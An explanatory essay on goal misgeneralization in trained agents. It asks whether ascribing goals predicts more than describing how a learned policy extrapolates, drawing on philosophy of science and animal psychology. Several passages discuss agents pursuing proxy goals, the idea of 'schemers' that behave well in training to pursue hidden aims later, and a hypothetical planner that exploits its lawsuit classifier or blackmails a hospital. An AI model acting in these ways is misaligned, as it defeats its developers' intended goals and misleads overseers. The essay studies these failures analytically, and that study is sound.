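# Does ascribing a goal to a trained agent predict more than describing how its learned function extrapolates?

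## What are the two ways of describing a trained agent?

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained AI agent still acts capably in a new environment but appears to pursue a goal other than the one its designers rewarded. The name ascribes a goal to the agent. Researchers can also describe the failure without mentioning goals, by saying that training produced a function from observations to actions and that this function gives bad results on inputs unlike those in training. They use both descriptions, sometimes in the same paper, and it is unclear whether ascribing a goal helps them predict anything they couldn't predict by describing the function alone.

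The two descriptions are easy to interchange, as an example from *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows. An agent moves through a simulated landscape full of obstacles and has to visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know at the start. It receives a positive reward for a correct sphere and a negative reward for a wrong one. In training, an "expert" bot often shared the landscape and visited the spheres in the right order. The agent learned to follow the expert, and to continue from memory when the expert dropped out partway through. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert", which always heads for a wrong sphere. The agent kept following the anti-expert despite repeated penalties, and scored far worse than it would have by moving at random. Its observations included its own past rewards, so it had the information it needed to change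 course throughout.

The agent can be described as having the goal of following its partner. While the partner was an expert, following it also meant visiting the spheres in order. With an anti-expert as its partner, the agent could no longer do both, and it kept following the partner. This description is a goal ascription, which is a claim that the agent pursues a stated outcome. An observer can use that claim to predict what the agent will do.

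In the other description, the partner's position was a reliable cue in training for where to move next, so the network learned to move towards the partner. It kept doing so when the partner's route was bad. Training also included a side task of predicting the partner's position, which would have pushed the network to represent it. This is an extrapolation description. It describes how the learned function extends to new inputs in terms of features and responses, without mentioning a goal. Nothing in the episode favours either description over the other.

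### Policy, reward and distribution shift

Most of the agents in this literature are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself so that the total reward grows. Training produces a policy, the function from what the agent observes to what it does. In current systems the policy is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights.

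The training distribution is the range of situations designers train the agent on and how often each occurs. A distribution shift is a change between those situations and the ones the agent now meets. The intended goal is the outcome the designers wanted and rewarded. A proxy goal is correlated with the intended goal in training but diverges from it after a shift.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) make this exact with a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. In most training mazes the cheese is in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" require the same moves. They treat a goal as a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to every step the agent takes, and scale the total reward to lie between 0 and 1. A maze distinguishes the two goals if some policy that is ideal for reaching the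 corner falls more than C short of the best possible score on cheese. Let α be the share of distinguishing mazes in training and β the larger share in deployment. Suppose that in every other maze, any policy that is ideal for the corner is also ideal for the cheese, and that training may produce any policy within ε of the best average score.

A corner-seeking policy then loses nothing in the ordinary mazes and at most 1 in each distinguishing maze, so its average loss in training is at most α. Training can accept the policy if α is no larger than ε, for example if one maze in a thousand is distinguishing and the tolerance is one per cent. In deployment the same policy can be perfect at reaching the corner and still score more than βC below the best possible score on cheese. The theorem shows that ordinary training permits this policy, but whether a network will learn it depends on what kinds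 of function the network and the training method favour.

### What counts as goal misgeneralization

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give an informal definition for reinforcement learners. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if it earns low reward after a shift because it "continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different reward". In their best-known experiment an agent had learned to collect a coin that always lay at the far end of a video-game level, and when they moved the coin it mostly ignored the coin and ran to the end. They contrast this with a capability failure, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible. (They also give a formal definition, which compares how well a goal-directed model and a mechanical model account for the agent's path.)

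Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization in terms meant to cover any learning system. A model is capable of a task in some setting if a little tuning, such as a new prompt or brief extra training, is enough to make it do the task well there. They call this definition of capability provisional. The model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if it does the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in a new setting, the model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one.

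Their agent among the spheres also provides a contrasting example, a capability failure. When they flipped its view of the world upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent.

The two definitions can classify the same agent differently. An agent might follow its partner expertly but be unable, even after brief tuning, to work out the order of the spheres on its own. Langosco and colleagues would say it misgeneralizes its goal, because it acts capably towards something other than the intended goal, while Shah and colleagues would count it as a capability failure, because it can't do the intended task.

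Neither definition requires a goal inside the network. "Appears to optimize" describes behaviour, and Shah and colleagues say outright that the model need not represent a goal internally. They draw on the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for predicting a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and aims. This makes their notion of a goal broad. Their appendix includes an image classifier that was trained on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow, and that afterwards answered "wolf" whenever a picture contained snow. They say one can interpret this as a misgeneralized goal of detecting snow. Ascribing that goal seems to predict nothing more than saying that the classifier answers "wolf" when there is snow.

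Later publications have not settled on one description. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines the failure in terms of goals, as an agent being robustly capable with respect to some other objective while doing very badly on the intended one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that a model may "draw incorrect general lessons from its training data". This is close to an extrapolation description, but it appears in a passage on how models acquire goals that conflict with their developers' intentions.

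Both 2022 papers place goal misgeneralization inside a wider class. Langosco and colleagues treat it as a type of out-of-distribution generalization failure, meaning a failure on inputs from a different distribution than the training data. Shah and colleagues call it a strict subset of generalization failures, and they start from two settings of a network's parameters that do equally well in training but behave differently afterwards. So every case of goal misgeneralization is also a case of a learned function extending to new inputs. The label may still mark off an important subset, since the agent that followed the anti-expert accumulated negative reward, whereas an agent that stands still or moves at random usually ends with 0 or 1. Whether the label also helps anyone foresee such harmful cases depends on how much the rival description already includes.

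### Three strengths of extrapolation description

The strongest extrapolation description is the complete function. Anyone who has the network's weights and a new observation can compute the action, or the probability of each action. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) observe that an agent's whole parameter set would trivially capture its behaviour. Their maze agents have 4.8 million parameters. Such a description is exact but compresses nothing, and using it in a new situation requires building or simulating that situation to get the observation.

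A summary in terms of features and responses contains much less: the agent "moves right" or "goes where its partner goes". *Bad Habits* (2023) explains a family of failures at this level. An agent's policy influences what it will observe, so some features become reliable cues along its usual route even though they have no bearing on the task. The agent learns to respond to these cues. When a change in the environment forces it off the route, the cues no longer hold and the learned responses give wrong results. The paper calls the cause policy confounding and the learned responses habits, and its explanation doesn't require a proxy goal. According to Abdel Sadek and colleagues, work on goal misgeneralization emphasizes shortcut reward functions rather than shortcut policies.

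A summary and a goal ascription are sometimes hard to tell apart. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape, some of them in two stages with a different object in each. They then put every agent in mazes containing two objects, covering all 276 pairings, and recorded which it reached first. For each agent, they gave every object a single score and assumed that the probability of choosing one object over another depended only on the difference between their scores. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairings correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73 per cent of the rest, where guessing would be right about half the time. Brown and Young describe the scores as what the agent values. But in a second model, fitted to a larger set of agents, they derive such scores from ten numbers, one for each colour or shape, and a list of weights on colours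 and shapes is just as naturally a summary of features and responses. The scores' success shows that a small description can predict a good deal, but not that the description has to mention goals.

The weakest version is a bare forecast that performance will drop, which requires knowing only that the inputs have changed. For the agent among the spheres, this forecast is correct for both the anti-expert and the upside-down view, but it doesn't distinguish the first case, where the agent walks competently into penalties, from the second, where it gets stuck. Almost any sensible goal ascription improves on this forecast, so beating it is weak evidence that goals are worth ascribing.

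### Predictive surplus

Predictive surplus is the set of correct predictions about new situations that a goal ascription yields but a given extrapolation description does not.

The surplus depends on the choice of E. Suppose an observer has watched the agent with the expert and predicts, from the goal of following its partner, that it will follow any partner on any route. The anti-expert test supports this prediction. The prediction is surplus if E is the bare forecast, but not if E is "it goes where its partner goes" or the complete function, run on the new scene. A claim that goals "add predictive power" is therefore indefinite unless it specifies which description they are compared with. Wrong predictions should count too, since otherwise an observer could increase the surplus by guessing recklessly.

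Both sets of predictions also have to be fixed before the test, because afterwards it is easy to find a goal that fits. Langosco and colleagues concede that other objectives could also explain what their agents did, and for most of their demonstrations they consider it enough that a plausible proxy exists. Another experiment, by Shah and colleagues, shows how much a goal can be adjusted to fit the results. An agent on a grid is rewarded for collecting apples, can be attacked by monsters, and can pick up shields that destroy them. The researchers trained it on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes, in which it often destroyed all the monsters early. It then kept collecting shields it no longer needed, though it also collected some apples. The researchers describe a spectrum of goals, from preferring shields only while there are monsters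 to always preferring them, and place the agent somewhere in the middle. But they relied on the test results to place it there, so the goal may be a fair redescription of the agent's behavior but is not a prediction of it. A summary such as "shields attract it somewhat" would have the same fault if someone wrote it after the test.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the goal misgeneralization lens "does not predict in advance" whether training will yield the intended goal or the misgeneralized one. An observer who knows the training set-up can list candidate goals, but usually needs some evidence of how the agent behaves to choose among them. A fair comparison therefore bases both descriptions on the same evidence and fixes them before changing the agent's situation.

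### Why advance prediction matters

Anyone who deploys an agent has to predict what it will do in situations where it has never been run. Having the weights is not enough, because no one can compute the agent's response to an observation they have not thought to construct. In practice, the deployer relies on a shorter description of the agent, so it matters which kind of description stays accurate in new situations.

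Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, regard beliefs, intentions and goals as the most natural abstractions for predicting what an agent will do, including when comprehensive safety evaluation is untenable. They also prove that knowing the goal is not enough. Their example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments and has learned the exact effects of both on its patients. Some new patients also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure. The system could have either of two internal models of the disease, which agree on everything observed so far. Under one model, the first treatment succeeds in 20% of the new patients and the second in 80%. Under the other, the first succeeds in 80% and the second in 40%. An observer who knows exactly what outcome the system maximizes therefore still cannot predict which treatment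 it will choose for these patients.

That result assumes the objective is known. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* adds that an agent may have internalised a goal that matched the training objective during training but is unrelated to it elsewhere. A deployer who predicts behaviour from goals may therefore be wrong about both the agent's goal and its beliefs about the world.

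## If the learned function fixes every action, what is left for a goal to predict?

A trained agent's policy determines what the agent does on every observation it could receive, so a goal seems to be just another name for something the policy already contains, and it is hard to see what it could add. Psychologists and philosophers of science debated this problem long before anyone trained a neural network. It also arises for hunger, thirst and belief, because observers use these states to connect what happens to an animal with what it does.

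### Why a goal seems to add nothing

Suppose an agent's weights no longer change, and let π be its complete policy, so that π(o) is the action it takes on observation o. (If the agent has a memory, o stands for everything it has observed so far.) If a goal ascription predicts action a on a new observation o, the prediction is correct only if π(o) is a, and in that case anyone who can compute π could have made the same prediction. So a goal ascription can't correctly predict any action that the complete policy doesn't. The same holds for an agent that acts partly at random, with probabilities in place of actions. To predict an outcome, such as whether the agent will reach the cheese, an observer also needs an exact description of how the environment responds to each action, and can then simulate the episode.

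The condition about the weights matters because two networks with different weights can compute the same function now but may compute different functions after further training. The argument therefore doesn't cover claims about what an agent will do after more training, unless the complete description also includes the weights and the training procedure.

Another weakness of goal ascriptions is that every policy has a goal if anything may count as one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues treat a goal as a reward function. For any policy π that picks one definite action for each observation, we can define a reward of 1 for each step on which the agent does what π would do, and 0 for every other step. Researchers usually discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t. Following π then yields a total of 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ), or 10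 if γ is 0.9. No policy can get more, and one that departs from π at step t loses at least γ^t. Every such policy is therefore optimal for the reward defined from it.

Shah and colleagues' agent with the upside-down view got stuck near the top of the map. Under this construction, it perfectly optimizes a reward for getting stuck in exactly that way. If that reward counts as a goal, there are no capability failures, and calling a failure "goal misgeneralization" doesn't distinguish it from any other.

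Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell describe an even simpler case in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), which is about recovering a reward function from an agent's behaviour. If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy earns the same total and is therefore optimal, so zero reward fits whatever the agent does. They note that requiring the observed policy to be the only optimal one helps little, because rewards arbitrarily close to zero can still meet that requirement. To choose among the rewards that fit, they favoured those under which departing from the observed policy loses a lot of reward, and penalized large rewards.

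Everyday talk about goals allows even more freedom. Bennett (1991) points out in *How to read minds in behavior* that desires and beliefs explain behaviour only in combination. An agent that walks away from the cheese may not want it, or may want it but believe it is somewhere else. An observer who can adjust both the desire and the belief after the fact can therefore fit any behaviour.

Ascribing a goal can rule out some behavior if we restrict the permitted goals beforehand. Suppose the reward may depend only on which object the agent reaches first, and no two objects may have the same reward. An agent that reliably chooses red over blue, blue over green and green over red is then not optimal for any permitted reward, because red would have to be worth more than itself. The single scores that Brown and Young fitted to their maze agents are a restriction of this kind. The scores' success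 on unseen pairings is informative partly because cycles like this one would have counted against them.

### Hempel's dilemma

Carl Hempel stated the general form of this worry in "The Theoretician's Dilemma" (1958). Scientists introduce theoretical terms, which refer to things they can't observe directly, in order to connect observations with one another. A term that fails to do this is unnecessary. A term that succeeds is also unnecessary, because a law could connect the same observations directly. The same reasoning applies to goals. An observer uses a goal to get from past behaviour to a prediction about future behaviour, so a rule that connects the two directly should serve just as well.

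A theorem by the logician William Craig makes the dilemma hard to dismiss. Craig showed how to replace any theory in a suitable formal language with one that has the same observable consequences but contains no theoretical terms. The replacement usually has infinitely many axioms. Like the complete policy, it leaves out nothing observable, but no one could work with it.

Hempel set out the dilemma in order to reject it. He argued that theories support inductive inferences as well as deductions, and that the replacement can lose the inductive ones. His example is white phosphorus. Suppose chemists know only that every sample of it smells of garlic, dissolves in turpentine and in ether, burns the skin, and ignites at 30°C. Other substances might share some of these properties, so none of the properties follows logically from the others, and Craig's replacement is empty. But a chemist who finds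 a lump with the other properties, and hasn't tested whether it ignites at 30°C, can reasonably conclude that it is probably phosphorus and expect it to ignite at that temperature. She couldn't make this inference from Craig's replacement, because it omits the term "phosphorus".

A goal could support the same kind of inference. Someone who has watched an agent walk to the cheese from three starting points might conclude that it pursues cheese, and expect it to walk there from a fourth. This inference is useful only to an observer who can't consult the complete policy, since π already specifies what the agent will do. Concluding that the agent moves towards yellow things may also lead to the same expectation. Hempel's reply therefore allows that goals could help with prediction, but it gives no reason to think that they help more than features do.

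### Dennett's case for short descriptions

Daniel Dennett, whose intentional stance Shah and colleagues borrow, argued in "True Believers" (1981) that even a perfect predictor would miss something by ignoring beliefs and desires. He imagines a Martian, who can compute all human movements from physics, competing with an Earthling at prediction. They watch a woman answer the telephone and hear her side of a conversation with her husband, who is coming home within the hour with his boss. She asks him to pick up some wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian can make the same prediction, but only after an enormous calculation, and has no idea how the Earthling managed it with so little information.

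In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett proposed that such a pattern is real when some description of the data is shorter than listing the data item by item. He illustrates this with the Game of Life, the mathematician John Conway's grid of cells that are on or off. A cell that is off turns on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is on stays on if two or three of them are. These rules determine everything that happens. But one arrangement of five cells, a "glider", re-forms one square further along a diagonal every four steps. Anyone who recognizes a glider can predict that in 400 steps it will be 100 squares further along the diagonal, without computing any cells. They risk being wrong, because the glider may hit something on the way, but they save a great deal of effort.

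*Two Tales of AI Takeover* applies Dennett's idea to a laboratory rat that has learned to press a lever when it hears a note. An experimenter has recorded that after the note the rat takes three steps forward, moves its paw down and receives a pellet. Now she puts the rat six steps from the lever. If it repeats its recorded movements, it will take three steps and paw at the air. Ascribing to it the goal of getting food predicts instead that it will walk as many steps as it needs to reach the lever, in this case six, and press it.

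The same essay also describes an animal whose behavior is harder to predict if we assume that everything it does serves one goal. An ant infected with a certain parasite still forages for itself, but every night it climbs a blade of grass, where a grazing animal may eat it, continuing the parasite's life cycle.

Dennett, however, compares the short description with physics and cell-by-cell computation, and almost any brief description would take less effort than those. "It walks to the lever and presses it" predicts the rat's behaviour at six steps as well as any claim about food does. The glider forecast also works without ascribing any aim to the glider. So the success of short descriptions doesn't yet favour goals over a summary in terms of features and responses.

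### Nine links or six

The psychologist Edward Tolman used the term "intervening variable" for an unobserved quantity that stands between causes and behaviour. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner recalled in chapter 10 of *Recent Issues* that he had called the conditions in question "third variables". He suggested that this difference in terms may mark where his approach diverged from what became cognitive psychology.

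Neal Miller's example of thirst shows when such a variable simplifies a description. A rat becomes thirsty if it goes for hours without water, eats dry food or receives an injection of salt solution. A thirsty rat presses a bar for water more often, drinks more, and tolerates more bitter quinine in the water before it stops drinking. Connecting each of the three causes directly to each of the three behaviours takes nine links, but connecting them through thirst takes only six, three leading in and three leading out. For m causes and n behaviours the numbers are m × n and m + n, so they are equal with two of each, and with one of each the variable adds a link.

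The six-link model also rules out some results. Suppose, for simplicity, that each cause adds a fixed amount to thirst and that each behaviour increases in proportion to thirst. If a day without water raises bar-pressing by 2 units and drinking by 6, drinking always rises three times as much as pressing, so an injection that raises pressing by 3 must raise drinking by 9. In the nine-link model, the injection could have any effect on drinking. Under these assumptions, if we measure how one cause affects all three behaviours and how the other two causes affect one of them, we can calculate the remaining four effects.

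So a single variable can predict more than a list of separate links. It can also be wrong. If the injection made rats drink more without pressing more, one quantity called thirst could not explain both behaviors.

Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl's "On a Distinction Between Hypothetical Constructs and Intervening Variables" (1948) examines how much someone commits to by using such a variable. They reserve "intervening variable" for a term that only summarizes measured relations. Thirst in this sense is a number calculated from the hours without water and the other causes, and statements about it are correct as long as the measured relations hold. A "hypothetical construct" refers to an entity or process that is assumed to exist, such as a particular state of the rat's brain, so a claim about it could be false even if all the measured relations held. They call what the term means beyond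 those relations its "surplus meaning."

Surplus meaning is different from predictive surplus. A construct can have a lot of surplus meaning and still predict nothing new, or predict wrongly. But the two are connected, because a pure summary of the three causes and three behaviours implies nothing about a fourth cause, such as a hot cage, while a claim about the concentration of the rat's body fluids might. A distribution shift is often like that fourth cause. If "its goal is the corner" only summarizes how an agent moved in the training mazes, it implies nothing about how the agent will move in a maze with a new kind of obstacle. To predict that, the speaker has to mean more than the summary, and the additional claim may be false.

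### Sober's test for a shared cause

The philosopher Elliott Sober looked for evidence that could favour an intervening variable over direct links. His *Black box inference* (1998) proposes a procedure for testing a model that has such variables against one that has none, and applies it to an experiment on conditioning and to the question of whether chimpanzees understand minds. (Sober uses "intervening variable" for something that may really exist and act as a cause, which MacCorquodale and Meehl would call a construct.)

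The test is statistical. If a situation produces two responses separately, then once the situation is fixed, knowing that one occurred gives no information about the other. The situation "screens off" the responses from each other. Suppose instead that both responses depend on a hidden state that varies even when the situation doesn't. The state is present half the time, and each response independently has a probability of 0.9 when it is present and 0.1 when it is absent. Each response then occurs half the time. Without a shared state, they would occur together in 25% of trials, but here they do so in 41% (half of 0.81 plus half of 0.01). An observer who has seen one response should therefore expect the other with a probability of 0.82 instead of 0.5.

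If a shared variable produces the behaviours, they should therefore remain correlated when the stimuli are held constant, whereas if separate links produce them, they should be independent. (The correlation would vanish if one could also hold the hidden state constant, but no one observes it.) The test requires at least two responses and a hidden state that varies even when the stimuli don't, because if the stimuli completely determine the state, there is no correlation to find. This complicates the test for trained agents, whose networks often give the same output each time they receive the same input.

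Andrews (2016), in *Snipping or Editing?*, describes how Sober later applied the test to chimpanzees. In earlier experiments, chimpanzees trying to steal food overwhelmingly reached through an opaque tunnel rather than a transparent one, and used a quiet trapdoor rather than a noisy one. They might have understood what their competitor could see and hear, or they might just as well have learned two unconnected lessons, that stealing tends to work when no one has a clear line of sight and that it tends to work when there is no noise. Sober proposed giving the same chimpanzees both tasks within a short time. If a belief about what the competitor will notice causes both choices, a chimpanzee that picks the opaque tunnel should be more likely to pick the quiet trapdoor. If the chimpanzees have learned two separate lessons, the choices should be uncorrelated once the stimuli are taken into account.

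Andrews objects that the correlation wouldn't show what the shared variable is. A chimpanzee with no notion of minds could group transparent tunnels and noisy doors together as situations that lead to detection, in the sense that litmus paper detects acid. It would behave exactly like one that thinks about what others notice. *Chimpanzee Mindreading and the Value of Parsimonious Mental Models* (2015) also concludes that Sober's approach does not answer the "logical problem", which is that a mind-reading chimpanzee must rely on the same observable cues as one that only reads behaviour.

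This objection applies to trained agents too. If an agent's failures were correlated across unrelated changes to its environment, that would support a common cause, but the cause could be either a goal or a feature that the network responds to everywhere. This ambiguity may matter less for prediction than for chimpanzee psychology. Someone who has found the common cause can predict one failure from another without knowing whether it is a goal. They need to know more about it only when predicting the effect of a change unlike those they have studied.

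Sober also explains why an observer shouldn't cite a goal to explain behaviour that a simpler description already covers. In *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds* (2000), he considers whether chimpanzees have beliefs about other minds as well as beliefs about objects. Chimpanzees may behave like humans in all the ways that beliefs about objects make possible. Attributing beliefs about other minds to them then makes the explanation no more parsimonious, unless they also do something that seems to require such beliefs. Even if they do, some other mechanism might be responsible. By the same reasoning, if "goes where its partner goes" already accounts for everything an agent has done, the observer needs to see some further behaviour before adding that the agent wants to follow its partner.

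### Are goals real, or only a way of describing behaviour?

Dennett's critics have mostly asked whether a mental state is real if ascribing it is just a good way to predict, which is a different question from the one here. Sober observes in *Parsimony and Models of Animal Minds* that philosophers concentrated on Dennett's alleged anti-realism about the mental, while scientists took up a set of distinctions they found useful. The question about realism came up again in the debate about AI risk.

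In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) criticize an argument that training is likely to produce "schemers", AI systems that behave well during training in order to pursue a hidden aim later. The argument is that many more possible goals lead to scheming than to honest good behaviour, so training will probably produce a goal that leads to scheming. Belrose and Pope reply that by the same reasoning neural networks should fail on all new data, since far more of the functions that fit the training examples fail elsewhere than generalize. In practice, networks usually generalize.

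One could object to the comparison that goals are more fundamental than behaviour, so it makes sense to count goals rather than functions. Belrose and Pope call this view goal realism. On this view, a network has a "slot" that holds a goal and a separate engine that pursues whatever the slot holds. They defend goal reductionism, the view that talk of goals only sorts behaviour into patterns. In their account, the network learns many heuristics that are activated in different contexts, and people may or may not be able to sum them up as a goal.

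One of their reasons is that an engine able to serve any goal would have to retain information that is useless for the goal it has, and training a whole network for one task generally works better than assembling it from reusable parts. This makes a clean slot for the goal less likely but not impossible, since evolution also selects whole organisms, and they have distinct organs.

Belrose and Pope also argue that finding an objective inside a system may not help anyone predict it. In their example, a hospital's planning system uses a language model to generate plans for an operation and a classifier to estimate how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, then selects the plan with the lowest estimate. An observer who ascribed to it the goal of avoiding lawsuits might expect that, if it considered enough plans, it would blackmail the hospital into cancelling all surgery. Belrose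 and Pope expect it to find plans that exploit the classifier's errors, such as having the staff clean the room constantly and never operate. This is only a thought experiment, but the difficulty is plausible. A good prediction would refer to the classifier's scores and the kinds of plan the language model proposes, which already make up most of an extrapolation description.

Their most general argument is that goals depend on behaviour, in the sense that an agent's goal cannot change unless its behaviour changes in some possible scenario. Behaviour in all possible scenarios is the complete policy, π, so this restates the point that a goal predicts nothing beyond π. A goal could still be the best guide for someone who has seen the agent in only a few scenarios. The argument also doesn't show that we should explain goals in terms of behaviour rather than weights, because the weights determine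 the policy, and anything that depends on the policy alone therefore depends on the weights too.

This allows a reply that accepts reductionism. Physicists reduced the temperature of a gas to the motion of its molecules, but temperature is still real. Goals might likewise reduce to internal mechanisms, such as whatever in the network represents an outcome and selects actions that lead to it. Belrose and Pope acknowledge in a note that a reductionist could reduce goals directly to brain states. A goal in this sense is a hypothetical construct. Two networks that have behaved identically so far may differ in whether they have it, and they could behave differently when their circumstances change.

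Belrose and Pope take their picture of the slot from Joe Carlsmith, whose report *Scheming AIs* is the main work they criticize, but he doesn't claim networks are built that way. He distinguishes "clean" goal-directedness, in which a goal is separable from the machinery that pursues it, from a "messy" kind that emerges from a tangle of local heuristics and impulses. He suspects humans fall somewhere in between. People can work out how to do an unfamiliar task, but they also take a cookie because they happened to walk past the jar.

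Some predictions are unsafe when an agent's goals and abilities are not cleanly separate. Carlsmith compares two equally able applicants for a job on a factory farm. One is an animal-rights advocate who wants to donate the wages to animal charities, and the other simply enjoys the work. If goals and abilities were separate, both would do the job equally well, but the advocate would probably do it worse because his compassion would get in the way. An observer who models an agent with a different goal but the same abilities could similarly misjudge how well it would perform.

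Carlsmith also describes someone who agrees that a model earns high reward in training, and will even call it goal-directed if others like, but won't predict what it will do elsewhere. This person says only, "It's a policy." No behavior outside training could prove them wrong, because they haven't ruled any out. Carlsmith's own analysis does make a prediction. His working assumption is that advanced models will act competently in new situations, and in the direction we would predict from the goals ascribed to them. He lists confusion about goal-directedness among the most likely ways that thinking about AI alignment could be substantially misguided.

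Belrose and Pope are closer to this position than their labels suggest. They hold that if the training data show behaviour that people would describe as pursuing a goal, a network that models the data well can usefully be described the same way. They also say it is an open question which patterns in the data will dominate in situations unlike training. Predicting what a deployed agent will do requires answering that question, whether goals are mechanisms or only patterns.

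The complete policy already predicts every action correctly, so no experiment could show that a goal predicts more. A goal could still predict more than "it moves towards yellow things", or than any other description short enough for a person to use. Whether it does depends on how networks actually extend what they learned, and finding out requires situations where the goal and the short description give different predictions.

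## What would a goal predict that an extrapolation might not?

An agent pursuing a goal does what achieves it, which depends on the circumstances. If we ascribe a goal to an agent, we can therefore work out what would achieve it in a new situation and predict that the agent will do that. With an extrapolation description, we instead base our prediction on how the agent responded to similar features in earlier situations. The predictions differ when the old responses would no longer achieve the goal but a different action would.

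### Iron filings, Romeo and the frog

The psychologist William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), illustrated this with a magnet and a pair of lovers. Iron filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card forever and never go around its edge. Romeo also moves straight towards Juliet when nothing is in the way, but if there is a wall between them, he climbs it or finds another way to her. For Romeo, James wrote, the end stays the same but "the path may be modified indefinitely".

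He drew the same contrast between air bubbles and a frog. Bubbles rising through water get trapped under an upturned jar, although they could escape by sinking a little way to its rim. A frog that needs to breathe also swims straight up, but when it meets the jar it explores, then goes back down and out round the rim, moving away from the air in order to reach it. "It swims upwards" correctly predicts what the frog does until it meets the jar, but not what it does next.

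However, James's frog explores restlessly, and an animal that swam about at random whenever something blocked it would also escape eventually. The escape therefore supports a goal only over a description that leaves out the restless swimming. A frog that turned straight down towards the rim would be better evidence of a goal.

### Persistence and plasticity

Half a century later, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, tried to define purpose for machines as well as animals. They called an object's behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed towards a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation in space or time to another object or event. By this definition, a torpedo that seeks its target behaves purposefully, but a clock doesn't, because its movement has no final condition.

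"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" distinguishes purposeful behaviour that uses feedback from purposeful behaviour that does not. In a feedback system, the remaining distance from the goal controls what the system does next, so a homing torpedo turns when its target turns. A snake strikes at a frog too fast for any signal from the frog to redirect it. Both may hit a still target, but only the torpedo should hit one that moves after the attack has begun.

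Tugby's *Teleology* (2024) explains two marks of goal-directed behaviour used by the philosopher Ernest Nagel, plasticity and persistence. Behaviour is plastic if the system can reach the goal along different paths or from different starting points. It is persistent if the system adjusts when something would otherwise keep it from the goal. An observer can test for both by changing the system's situation, without knowing how it works inside. Both come in degrees, because one system may compensate for many disturbances and another for only a few. A useful goal ascription should therefore state which disturbances the agent will overcome.

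By these standards, a marble in a bowl seems to have the goal of reaching the bottom. It gets there from any side and returns if pushed away. Nagel tried to exclude such cases by requiring that the variables governing the behaviour be independent of one another. Bedau replies in *Goal-directed systems and the good* that a pendulum hanging from a rubber band whose length changes with temperature satisfies the most straightforward reading of this condition but still has no goal.

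To predict what the marble will do, we don't need to decide whether it has a goal. In an ordinary bowl, "it rolls downhill" predicts everything that the goal predicts. If the bowl has a dent halfway up its side, the goal does worse, because it predicts that a marble in the dent will continue to the bottom, when in fact the marble stays there. Similarly, "it turns towards the signal from the target" predicts the torpedo's pursuit as well as a goal does. Persistence is informative when the agent has to do something that this kind of local rule rules out, as the frog does when it swims down.

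### Five predictions

The biologist E. S. Russell listed several marks of goal-directed activity in a 1945 chapter, which the Nature Institute reprinted in abridged form as *Goal-Directed Activity in Life* (2018). An animal usually persists until it reaches the goal, tries another method if one fails, and stops when it succeeds. Together with the accounts above, his list suggests five predictions for a trained agent.

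A goal would predict, among other things, that the agent will get past new obstacles. A detour test checks this by blocking or changing the usual route to the outcome and recording whether the agent finds another. Persistence along the old route is not enough to show a goal, since Russell himself notes that persistence can be stereotyped. For example, a pair of sparrows rebuilt their nest in his roof gutter every time someone cleared it away.

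A goal would also predict replanning after a disruption. If a gate shuts halfway along the route, an agent that pursues the outcome should plan a new sequence of actions from where it is. An agent that chooses each action only in response to what it sees would also get back on course, so the two are hard to tell apart. The clearest cases of replanning are actions that make sense only because of later ones, such as going back for a key to a door that is still out of sight.

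An agent that pursues an outcome should also use new means when the old ones fail. James describes a headless frog that wipes acid off its right knee with its right foot. If an experimenter has amputated that foot, the frog will often use the left one. Nerves could produce this behavior if they were connected so that continued irritation eventually moved the other leg. Two earlier writers, Pflüger and Lewes, argued that it couldn't be mere machinery, because a trigger that fires one barrel of a gun doesn't fire the other when the first is empty. James attributes these movements to arrangements of cells and fibres in the spinal cord, and compares their regularity to a jumping-jack's.

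Russell's example of *Stentor*, a single-celled animal, raises the same difficulty. When irritating particles drift onto it, it bends away, reverses the beating of its hairs, contracts into its tube, and finally breaks loose and swims off. The order can vary a little. The rule "it tries another of its four responses while the irritation lasts" predicts this behavior about as well as the goal of escaping the irritation does. A new means is stronger evidence of a goal if the observer couldn't have listed it beforehand.

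The fourth prediction is that the agent will stop when it has the outcome, or when the outcome is no longer worth having. According to Russell, the agent stops even if someone else supplies the outcome. A beetle struggling on its back stops if you give it a twig to cling to. A rabbit that has lost blood normally makes new red cells, but it makes no extra ones if a transfusion quickly replaces the blood. A routine that always runs to completion would continue in both cases, but a response to a trigger might also stop, because the twig may take away the sensation that made the beetle struggle. In outcome devaluation, the experimenter avoids this problem by making the outcome worthless somewhere else and then returning the agent to the original situation with all its cues in place. Psychologists have long used this procedure to distinguish goal-directed action from habit in animals.

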